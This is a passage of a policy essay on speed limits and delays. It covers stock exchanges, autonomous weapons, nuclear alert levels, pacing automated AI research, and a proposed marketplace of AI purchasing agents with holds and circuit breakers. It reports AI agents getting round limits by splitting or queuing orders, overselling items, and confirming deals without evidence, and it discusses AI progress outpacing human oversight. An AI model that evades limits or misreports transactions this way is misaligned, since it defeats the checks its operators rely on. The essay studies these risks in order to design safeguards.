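| IEX's D-Limit order, 2020 | All incoming orders, while IEX reprices offers at risk of sniping | The SEC approved it, and a court upheld the approval in 2022 |
| IEX Options, 2025 | As with D-Limit, for options | The SEC approved it, and a court upheld the approval in 2026 |

Larger exchanges opposed the Chicago plan. The NYSE's parent company then bought the Chicago exchange for $70 million and withdrew the plan in 2018, so nobody learned whether a delay that openly favoured market makers would have survived a full review.

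The SEC opened proceedings on EDGA's plan in 2019 and decided in 2020 that the exchange had not shown that the delay was targeted well enough at sniping. EDGA would have delayed every order to trade immediately, all day, whereas D-Limit changes an offer's price only when IEX's formula predicts that the market is about to move against the offer.

IEX had unusually good data to support D-Limit when Citadel Securities challenged it in court. About 24% of IEX's trading took place while the formula was predicting a price move, which it did for only 0.007% of the day, or less than two seconds. Ordinary investors can't time their orders to such moments, so the court accepted the data as evidence of sniping.

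Citadel also challenged the options exchange, which the SEC approved in September 2025. This time IEX had no trading data because the exchange had not opened. The SEC relied partly on letters from five market makers. One said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce sniping, and another had left the business because of the cost of staying fast. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options, so a change in one stock's price can make thousands of offers out of date.

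IEX estimated that its protection would affect prices for less than 0.001% of the day on average, though up to 0.2% for some options. Citadel wanted the SEC to measure the proportion of orders affected instead. Rosenbaum replied that snipers' orders arrive when the protection is active, so a better tool would look more harmful by this measure. Citadel answered that ordinary investors might trade at those moments too. The judge thought this conceivable but found no evidence for it. Data from the new exchange could show whether they do.

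Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reported that at the hearing, Citadel's lawyer also called the delay unfair because it favoured one group of sophisticated traders. The court rejected all of Citadel's arguments in May 2026, and the exchange could open later that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). But the court only had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, so its ruling is weak evidence that the delay will make options cheaper to trade.

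Even a successful proposal takes a long time. IEX applied in January 2025, but OCC (2026), which settles U.S. options trades, did not announce that it would serve the new exchange until October 2026.

### Ways around a limit

People can avoid a limit without breaking it, and AI agents may find the same routes without anyone telling them to.

| Way around | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
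| Moving elsewhere | A trader uses an exchange without a delay | Apply the rule to the asset or the owner, wherever they trade |
| Splitting an action | An agent makes nine purchases of $4,500 instead of one of $40,500 | Add up related actions over several days |
| Claiming an exemption | A firm describes its ordinary trading as market making | Attach duties to the exemption, such as offering prices all day, and check them |
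| Paying for priority | A firm rents the space nearest to the exchange's computers | Give everyone cables of equal length, or trade in batches |
| Queuing early | An agent requests 50 purchases today so that one will be ready tomorrow | Limit pending requests and charge for cancelling them |

Splitting is an old problem in banking. American banks have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so they add up what each customer deposits in a day. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, even if the customer got the money legally.

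AI agents make splitting easier because one owner can run hundreds of them under different accounts. Counting by account would miss most of the activity, so the operator has to know who owns each agent. Adding up each owner's actions also flags some honest customers. A school that orders books from 40 small publishers in a week may look like a buyer avoiding a limit. The operator should hold such purchases for review instead of rejecting them automatically.

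An agent's claim that its own purchase is urgent needs the same independent check as a person's. Software can compare the claim with something the agent can't change, such as warehouse stock levels.

### From a race on speed to a race on payment

When speed no longer decides who goes first, participants can pay for priority instead, as they do on blockchains. Ethereum, a large blockchain, processes transactions in groups called blocks, about every 12 seconds. This resembles batching, but the transactions in a block still run one after another at different prices. Whoever assembles the block chooses their order and usually puts those with the highest fees first.

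*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2020) describes how trading programs repeatedly raised the fees they offered to get ahead of each other when a price on a blockchain exchange was out of date. If an outdated price is worth $1,000 to the first buyer, several programs may bid the fee up to nearly $1,000.

In a frequent batch auction, such bidding benefits the market maker. On Ethereum, the fee goes to whoever assembles the block, and the person with the outdated price still loses $1,000. Letting traders pay to go first therefore removes the reason to build faster cables but doesn't prevent that loss.

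Arbitrum, a faster network built on Ethereum, used to process transactions in the order they arrived, which encouraged firms to compete on speed. In April 2025 it began delaying transactions by 200 milliseconds and auctioning an exemption every minute. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) found that two bidders won more than 90% of these auctions. About 22% of exempt transactions failed, so the auctions had not stopped firms from flooding the network with speculative attempts.

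Selling priority is probably less wasteful than a race to build faster equipment, since the operator can spend the money on something useful. But it gives the operator a reason to keep sniping profitable, just as exchanges profit from selling speed. The operator could avoid this conflict of interest by paying the money to the people whose outdated prices attracted the bids.

### When a limit holds

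A limit is much easier to enforce if one operator controls access. Taiwan's dominant exchange, for example, could change nearly the whole market in a day. A company can get the same kind of control over its AI agents by keeping passwords and payment details in a gateway, a program that every action has to pass through. The gateway won't help if an agent has its own copy of the bank password, or if an employee can sign up for another agent with a company credit card.

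The rule also has to cover substitutes for whatever it restricts. Singapore's hold on large bank transfers doesn't stop a victim from sending cryptocurrency. Similarly, a company that delays deletions should delay overwriting. Before choosing a limit, the company should list the other ways to get the same result and decide which to include.

Finally, somebody has to be able to check whether participants comply. An exchange's records show exactly when a firm cancelled an order, so Italy's half-second threshold was easy to check. It is harder to tell whether a firm was really making a market, because the answer depends partly on its intentions.

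A company can test its own limit by trying to get around it. It could ask several agents to buy $40,000 of equipment in small orders from different suppliers, with a safeguard that cancels every order before payment. If none of the orders triggers a review, the company should fix how it adds up purchases before it considers a longer delay.

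## Agree on limits between rivals with no common regulator

A regulator can penalize an exchange for refusing to add a delay, but nobody can do that to China or the United States. Two countries might both be safer if their automated weapons were slower, yet keep them fast because each fears the other will do the same. Each will agree to a limit only if it believes that it can safely wait and that it would notice if the other side stopped waiting.

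### How a "flash war" could start

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares automated forces to trading programs. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that markets have circuit breakers for prices that move too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar. In a later interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he asked whether automated forces could start a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control.

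Suppose two countries patrol a disputed border with armed drones. Each side's drones may return fire without human approval and can call in others nearby. One drone misclassifies a malfunction as an attack and fires. If each side takes five seconds to respond, they exchange 12 volleys in the first minute, with more drones joining each time. By the time a commander has spent ten minutes working out what happened, the battle is over. Both countries' leaders then have to decide whether the other side attacked on purpose.

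As with the booksellers on Amazon, each side's rule looks reasonable by itself. But stopping the loop is much harder than it was in the Flash Crash, when one exchange paused buyers and sellers together. A country can pause only its own weapons, and it may lose them if the other side keeps shooting.

The comparison fits some weapons better than others. Fighting can't escalate faster than the weapons arrive, so a flash war is most plausible with weapons that act almost as soon as someone decides to use them, such as cyberattacks, jamming and drones at close range. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so a computer that shortens the decision by five minutes hardly speeds up the war, though it may remove the time in which somebody would have noticed a mistake.

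Speed is only one of the dangers. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists others, such as planners who rely on brittle recommendations they can't explain, and states that think AI has changed the balance of power. A delay might give planners time to question a recommendation, but it wouldn't reassure a state that thinks its rival is pulling ahead.

### One wargame with machine-speed forces

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the American research organization RAND used a wargame to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a conventional conflict. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that nobody had intended.

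The players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This is risky, because a government that lets its weapons fire without human approval shows that it is serious but gives up the time it would need to back down. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If a ship turns away to show restraint, a program may treat it as an easier target.

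One game is weak evidence, though. It shows that players can escalate by accident this way, but not how often real governments would. Even if the game were a fair sample of real crises, one escalation in one game would be compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. A wargame's designers also decide how its machines behave, so they may build in some of the escalation themselves. To find out whether speed was the cause, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without a delay. RAND called its report exploratory and recommended more games.

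AI players make it easier to repeat a game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. League and Dawson say nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from. A model might escalate because of its training, the wording of the scenario or the options the designers gave it. A game in which the players take turns can test what an AI system would choose, but not whether events would move too fast for the people in charge.

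### More time for nuclear decisions

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. According to Rodriguez's introduction to the interview with Scharre, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five. He correctly treated the warning as a false alarm.

The United States and Russia still keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. A president who wants to launch them before the enemy's warheads land may have ten minutes or less to decide. Taking missiles off high alert, or de-alerting, would force even an impatient leader to wait longer before launching. For example, a country can store the warheads away from the missiles, or install physical blocks that crews need hours to remove.

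Rivals have adopted limits without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded the next month by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. But the Cold War was ending and the American missiles were already due for retirement, so this is weak evidence that rivals would do the same in a tense period.

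In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it sets no minimum time for the decision and includes no inspections. A president with two minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation would still satisfy it.

Some people want more automation rather than limits on it. Adam Lowther, a defence expert quoted in Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, argued that the United States may need an AI-based automated response system to keep its nuclear deterrent credible.

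De-alerting could encourage a first strike. If a country needs a day to put its warheads back on its missiles, an enemy might destroy them during that day. De-alerting could also cause a race in a crisis. Once one side starts to put its warheads back, the other has to do the same, and whoever finishes first has a brief advantage.

The usual reply is that a country doesn't need speed if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 90% of a country's 400 land-based missiles. If the country also has 100 missiles on submarines that the enemy can't find, it would still have 140 left, enough to make the attack suicidal. Its president could wait to see whether the warning is real. Even an automated system that took over after the president's death could wait for hours, because the submarines would still be there.

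This is a good reply for countries with such submarines. But a country with only 20 land-based missiles would have two left, so it has a much stronger reason to launch on a warning or let a machine decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly concludes that states are less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are more confident that their forces would survive.

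AI may also reduce that confidence. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried that AI, combined with more sensors, could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming easier to find. That fear alone could lead a country to shorten its decision time. Countries that want slower decisions should therefore start with land-based missiles, leave their submarines on patrol, and avoid threatening the other side's submarines.

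### A speed limit on automated AI research

AI developers have a similar problem. Their AI systems write code and run experiments that help build more capable systems, which then do the same work faster. This decision loop speeds itself up, so the gap between its speed and that of the people overseeing it can grow even if they don't slow down.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

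Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. IFP, an American think tank, says that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR saw internal data that Epoch AI did not have. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

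Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than twice the work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra roughly guesses ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find. At that rate, researchers would do ten months' worth of work during a one-month safety review, unless AI also sped up the review.

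Even a careful review can come out months after the date it covers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after that date. At twice the old pace, models improve in that time as much as they used to in almost eight months.

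In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify what this would involve, and there are now several versions of the idea.

IFP proposes something like a circuit breaker for automated research. Experts would decide which kinds of research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to new uses for existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

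In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes something closer to a holding period. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would confirm that they had. He says this doesn't mean halting training. Anthropic has committed to admitting the evaluators, but Amodei thinks limiting the pace requires coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments. Anthropic is among the leaders, so it might benefit from a limit that kept competitors from catching up.

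AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability, perhaps starting with American rules. This would limit what the loop produces but not how fast each step runs.

All these proposals face the same objection as de-alerting, that whoever slows down may lose. The reply about submarines is hard to apply to AI, because a developer has no obvious equivalent of a force that remains effective however far ahead its rival gets. IFP proposes extending the American lead, partly through stricter controls on chips, so that the United States can slow down and stay ahead. That could work for the leader, but a country already behind has no lead to give up, and the controls give it another reason to hurry.

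The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that coordination among democracies is not enough for risks this large. It calls for a United Nations process to develop checks that work between rivals who don't trust each other.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. Like the statement by Biden and Xi, the call doesn't specify how much time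 people need to step in. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and these could specify that time.

### What each side can check

A rival's promise to wait is useful only if breaking it takes longer than the other side needs to notice and respond. The speed gap applies here too, with cheating as the harm.

| Limit | What a rival can check | Time needed to break it |
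|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored away from missiles | Storage sites and missiles, through inspections and satellites | Hours to days |
| A delay in weapons software | Very little, except how the weapons behave in exercises | Seconds |
| A cap on computing power for AI research | Large data centres, their electricity use and perhaps what they run | Minutes in an existing data centre, months or years to build a secret one |

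If a country needs three days to put its warheads back and inspectors check every day, its rival gets at least two days' warning. Removing a delay from software gives no such warning, because the owner can replace the code the day after inspectors read it and may already have a copy without the delay. Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could watch for such changes, but few armies would give a rival's inspectors that access.

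Computing power falls between the two. Advanced AI needs large data centres, which are hard to hide, but the same chips can run forbidden research or an ordinary chatbot. IFP describes four ways to tell the difference: meters that infer the type of work from signs such as power use, security features in the chips, spot checks that re-run a sample of the work, and a trusted AI inspector that reports only whether someone broke the agreement and then wipes its memory.

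Spot checks work best against large-scale cheating. Suppose inspectors re-run one randomly chosen job in every 1,000 and always recognize a forbidden one. A developer that needs 5,000 forbidden jobs has a 99% chance of being caught, but one that needs only 100 has about a 10% chance. Secret data centres would escape the checks, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for them.

None of these tools is ready, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. It warns that without the tools, governments might have to rely on sweeping inspections or shut down data centres, which would turn a speed limit into a pause. A cap on computing power also leaves out half of Cotra's calculation, because better methods can speed up progress on the same chips.

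Countries can sometimes agree to keep their weapons a certain distance apart instead of agreeing on limits to the weapons' software. If both sides keep their armed drones at least 50 kilometres apart, and the drones fly at 150 kilometres an hour, they will take at least ten minutes to meet, whatever their software does and even if both sides attack at once. Each side can watch for violations with its own radar. Cyberattacks cross any distance almost instantly, so for those, rivals may have to settle for a direct phone line between the people who can switch the programs off.

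## Combine the measures in a marketplace of AI agents

Companies that trade on an online marketplace are rivals too, but unlike rival armies, they share an operator who controls access and can apply the same limits to everyone.

Suppose 400 companies use AI agents to buy office equipment, packaging and spare parts from 100 suppliers, which sell through their own agents. The buyers' agents place 5,000 orders a day, worth $5.65 million in total.

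| Order size | Orders a day | Average order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 4,500 | $300 | $1.35m |
| $1,000 to $20,000 | 450 | $4,000 | $1.8m |
| Over $20,000 | 50 | $50,000 | $2.5m |

The marketplace employs five reviewers. At ten minutes an order, each can check about 36 orders a day, so together they can check 180, fewer than 4% of the total. The operator could start with these rules:

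| Action | Rule | If nobody responds | Similar control already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, asking questions, cancelling | Takes effect at once | No response needed | Free browsing and cancellation in online shops |
| Asking suppliers for offers | The marketplace collects offers for two minutes | Late offers miss the round | Exchanges' opening and closing auctions |
| Ordering up to $20,000 from a familiar supplier | Automatic checks, then at once | No response needed | Brokers' automatic trading limits |
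| Ordering more than $20,000 | Six working hours' hold | The order goes ahead | Singapore's hold on large transfers |
| Paying a new supplier or new bank details | Six working hours' hold | The marketplace cancels the order | DBS's 12-hour wait for new payees |
| Ordering during unusual activity | A rate limit, then a pause | The full pause continues | Exchanges' circuit breakers |

Online shops, banks and stock markets already use the controls in the last column, but using them together on purchasing agents is still a proposal.

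### The first offer usually wins

Speed matters in such a market even without sniping, because agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

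A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. A customer who values a dish with outdoor seating at $20 gains $11 by buying it for $9, but loses $9 by buying it at that price from a restaurant without outdoor seating.

Every model chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% against 13.3%).

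Being listed first mattered much less. When a search returned three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each about equally often. The agents therefore probably accept an offer before the others arrive, a problem that batching could solve.

The models are all more than a year old, and the experiment doesn't show how much buyers lose when their agents take the first offer. If the offers are equally good, they lose nothing. But agents did worse with more choice. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poor early offers are part of the reason.

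Later studies have examined related behaviour but have not repeated this test. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced even agents on the other side of the market, which had no need to match it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained selling agent that pursued one buyer because its opening bid was slightly higher, and captured 1.5% of the possible gain. A trained agent tested all the buyers first and captured 84.7%. Training may therefore fix the habit, but a marketplace doesn't choose which models its customers use.

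### Collect offers for two minutes

When a buyer's agent asks for offers, the marketplace collects them for two minutes. Software then removes offers that miss a requirement and delivers no more than ten together. It also shuffles them, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favour options they see early. Some agents may still pick the first offer on the list, but a supplier can't get the first place by responding quickly.

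A round of a tenth of a second may suit a stock exchange, but it would be too short here. If one supplier's agent answers in three seconds and another's in 50, even a round of several seconds would include only the first. A two-minute round includes both and adds little to the wait when the goods take days to arrive.

Haggling needs a limit too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain faster and faster to get their users better deals. They want guardrails in place beforehand, since people often can't supervise agents in real time, but they don't propose a speed limit. The marketplace could allow each side one offer per two-minute round, for up to five rounds, so that an agent gains nothing from being able to write 1,000 counteroffers a second.

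*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also suggests a tiny tax on each interaction. At one cent a message, an agent that sends 200 messages would pay $2 and one that sends a million would pay $10,000. The tax discourages agents from flooding the marketplace with messages, but a cap is fairer because a rich company can't pay to exceed it.

*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) gives a more general reason to fix such rules first. Agents may learn whatever a market rewards, including speed and strategic delay, so well-behaved agents aren't enough if the rules reward bad behaviour. The paper compares continuous trading with batch auctions but doesn't recommend an interval, and it covers financial markets, where every share is the same. Suppliers' offers differ in quality and delivery date, so a single price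 can't apply to them all. The marketplace could still use a single-price auction for identical goods in short supply, such as the last 50 monitors of one model.

### Which orders wait

Software processes most orders without waiting for a person. It checks the buyer's budget, adds up orders from all agents with the same owner so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting an order among them, and reserves the goods.

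Reserving the goods matters because agents oversell. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents, in which the market did not reserve items automatically. All five models tested tried to promise the same item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions, and did so more often when given sales targets and deadlines. Agents also confirmed transactions without the required evidence, so the marketplace should release payment only when the courier's records show a delivery.

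The marketplace holds about 130 orders a day: the 50 largest, 60 that involve a new supplier or new bank details, and 20 that software flags as possible mistakes. The 50 largest make up 1% of orders but 44% of the money. Lowering the threshold from $20,000 to $1,000 would raise the number of holds to about 580 a day, more than three times what the reviewers can check.

Agents can make mistakes that break no rule. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents representing 69 employees agreed to 186 sales of real belongings without anyone's approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The owner would have spotted the mistake immediately, so each company should name an employee to receive a notice of every held order.

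That employee, a deputy or a marketplace reviewer can cancel the order during this clearance period, and the supplier must not ship it until the period ends. A reviewer who has checked the order can release it early. For payments to new bank details, the delay formula gives roughly six working hours if 2% of the payments are fraudulent, each fraud costs $5,000, waiting costs $2 an hour, and reviewers would catch 90% of frauds, taking two hours on average.

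If nobody responds, a larger order may be safer to let through than a payment to new bank details. Suppose 1% of unanswered large orders are mistakes that cost $10,000 each after the buyer returns the goods, and wrongly stopping an order costs $300. Letting these orders through costs an average of $100 each, while stopping them costs $297. Letting a payment to new bank details through also costs $100 on average, but stopping it costs about $39 if a wrongly stopped payment causes $40 of trouble, so the marketplace should cancel the payment.

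*Virtual Agent Economies* also suggests that higher bids may need extra approval, but leaves open how high and who should approve them.

### What triggers a pause

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers with several levels. Warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources, would trigger them. The first response might be higher fees or a rate limit for the fastest agents, and the last might be a pause on all non-essential activity. Activity resumes once somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal doesn't set thresholds or time limits, or define "essential".

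The marketplace could use three levels:

1. If an agent places more than five times its usual number of orders in an hour, software holds it to its usual rate and alerts its owner.
2. If one supplier suddenly receives most of the orders for a type of product, new orders queue for 15 minutes, and the supplier sees the queue.
3. If the whole marketplace receives more than three times its usual number of orders in ten minutes, all new orders stop until the engineer on call restarts them.

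Cancellations and deliveries continue at every level.

The second level only slows orders, because crowding can be reasonable. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which between 14 and 37 of 50 AI shippers made the same carrier their first choice on the first day. Switching to another company's model didn't change the favourite, which in one case was the cheapest of the very reliable carriers. That carrier's price then rose to the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. A supplier that can see the queue can raise its price or turn orders down sooner.

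The third level counts orders over ten minutes because one-minute counts vary too much by chance. The marketplace receives about 3.5 orders a minute. If they arrive independently, a one-minute count would exceed three times the average about once a day, but a ten-minute count almost never would. If a fault made every agent order ten times as fast, the trigger would still stop them in a little over two minutes, after about $50,000 of orders had gone through without being held. If people had to stop the agents instead and took 15 minutes to respond, about $330,000 would go through. The real trigger should compare orders with the usual number for that time of day.

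The guidance on interrupting agents that experts agreed on in Singapore in 2026 adds that people should be able to redirect an agent without ending all its work, so a buyer could correct a wrong budget and let the agent continue. It leaves the thresholds to whoever deploys the agents. Stopping one agent may not be enough, since it may have hired another to arrange transport. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore recommends tracking delegated work so that an operator can stop that too.

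### Test the rules on copies of the same market

The operator should first try the rules in a simulation, and Wang and colleagues offer a good method for this. They ran three markets for 30 simulated days, saved them, and started 45 seven-day tests from copies. Tests from the same market began with the same goods, agents and history, so differences in starting conditions couldn't explain the results.

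The marketplace could run such copies with and without its limits and plant the same problems in both. These could include a wrong budget, a supplier with no stock and a fraudulent change of bank details. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated supply chain, would be useful for slower problems because it includes late deliveries, unpaid invoices and bankruptcies.

The agents also need a chance to adapt. Those in the Microsoft experiment did not learn from earlier purchases, so a similar test would miss an agent that gradually discovers how to split its orders. Inverso and colleagues point out that a simulation covers only some of the ways a market can behave. They recommend describing the rules mathematically, which could let the operator prove simple properties, for example that the system never promises one item to two buyers.

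### Run a trial in half the product categories

Next, the operator could run the triggers for two weeks without letting them stop anything, and count what they would have stopped. After that, the operator needs a comparison group.

Testing the limits on a random half of the buyers would give misleading results. If both halves want the same printers, buyers without limits will get them first, and the limits will look worse than they would if everyone had them. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) analyses this kind of bias and shows that the number of pairs of customers with the same first choice sets an upper bound on the matches lost to competition. The operator can avoid much of the problem by applying the limits to a random 10 of its 20 product categories, then swapping the two groups after eight weeks. Both groups should keep the automatic checks.

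If one order in 1,000 is harmful, each group would have about 140 harmful orders in eight weeks without the limits. A fall to 70 would be hard to explain by chance, unless one bad supplier caused many of the harmful orders. A runaway that happens once every few years probably won't occur during the trial, so the operator has to test for it with drills.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Losses from bad orders after refunds, compared between the groups |
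| Legitimate activity delayed | Hours that good orders waited, and the deadlines they missed |
| False halts | Pauses after which staff found nothing wrong |
| Activity moved elsewhere | Companies' purchases on other sites, from their own accounts |

The last measure can change the conclusion. Suppose a marketplace's losses fall from $100,000 to $60,000, but 30% of its orders have moved to a site without limits. If those orders go wrong as often as before, they still cost $30,000. Total losses are then $90,000, so the limits have prevented only $10,000 of harm.

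### Signs that the limits are failing

Some problems will appear only after the trial, so the operator should keep watching for these signs:

- Many orders come in just under $20,000, which suggests that agents have learned where the threshold is.
- Holds expire before anyone has looked at them. At 200 holds a day, the reviewers fall behind by 20 orders every day.
- Reviewers approve nearly everything, including fake bad orders that the operator has planted.
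- The fastest suppliers still win more orders than their prices and quality would explain.
- Staff routinely override pauses, or companies mark ordinary orders as urgent.

The operator can't rely on complaints to tell whether the limits work, because companies that are losing money may not notice. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model. For the same items, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had tried both preferred the weaker model's results. The operator should therefore compare what different companies pay for identical goods.
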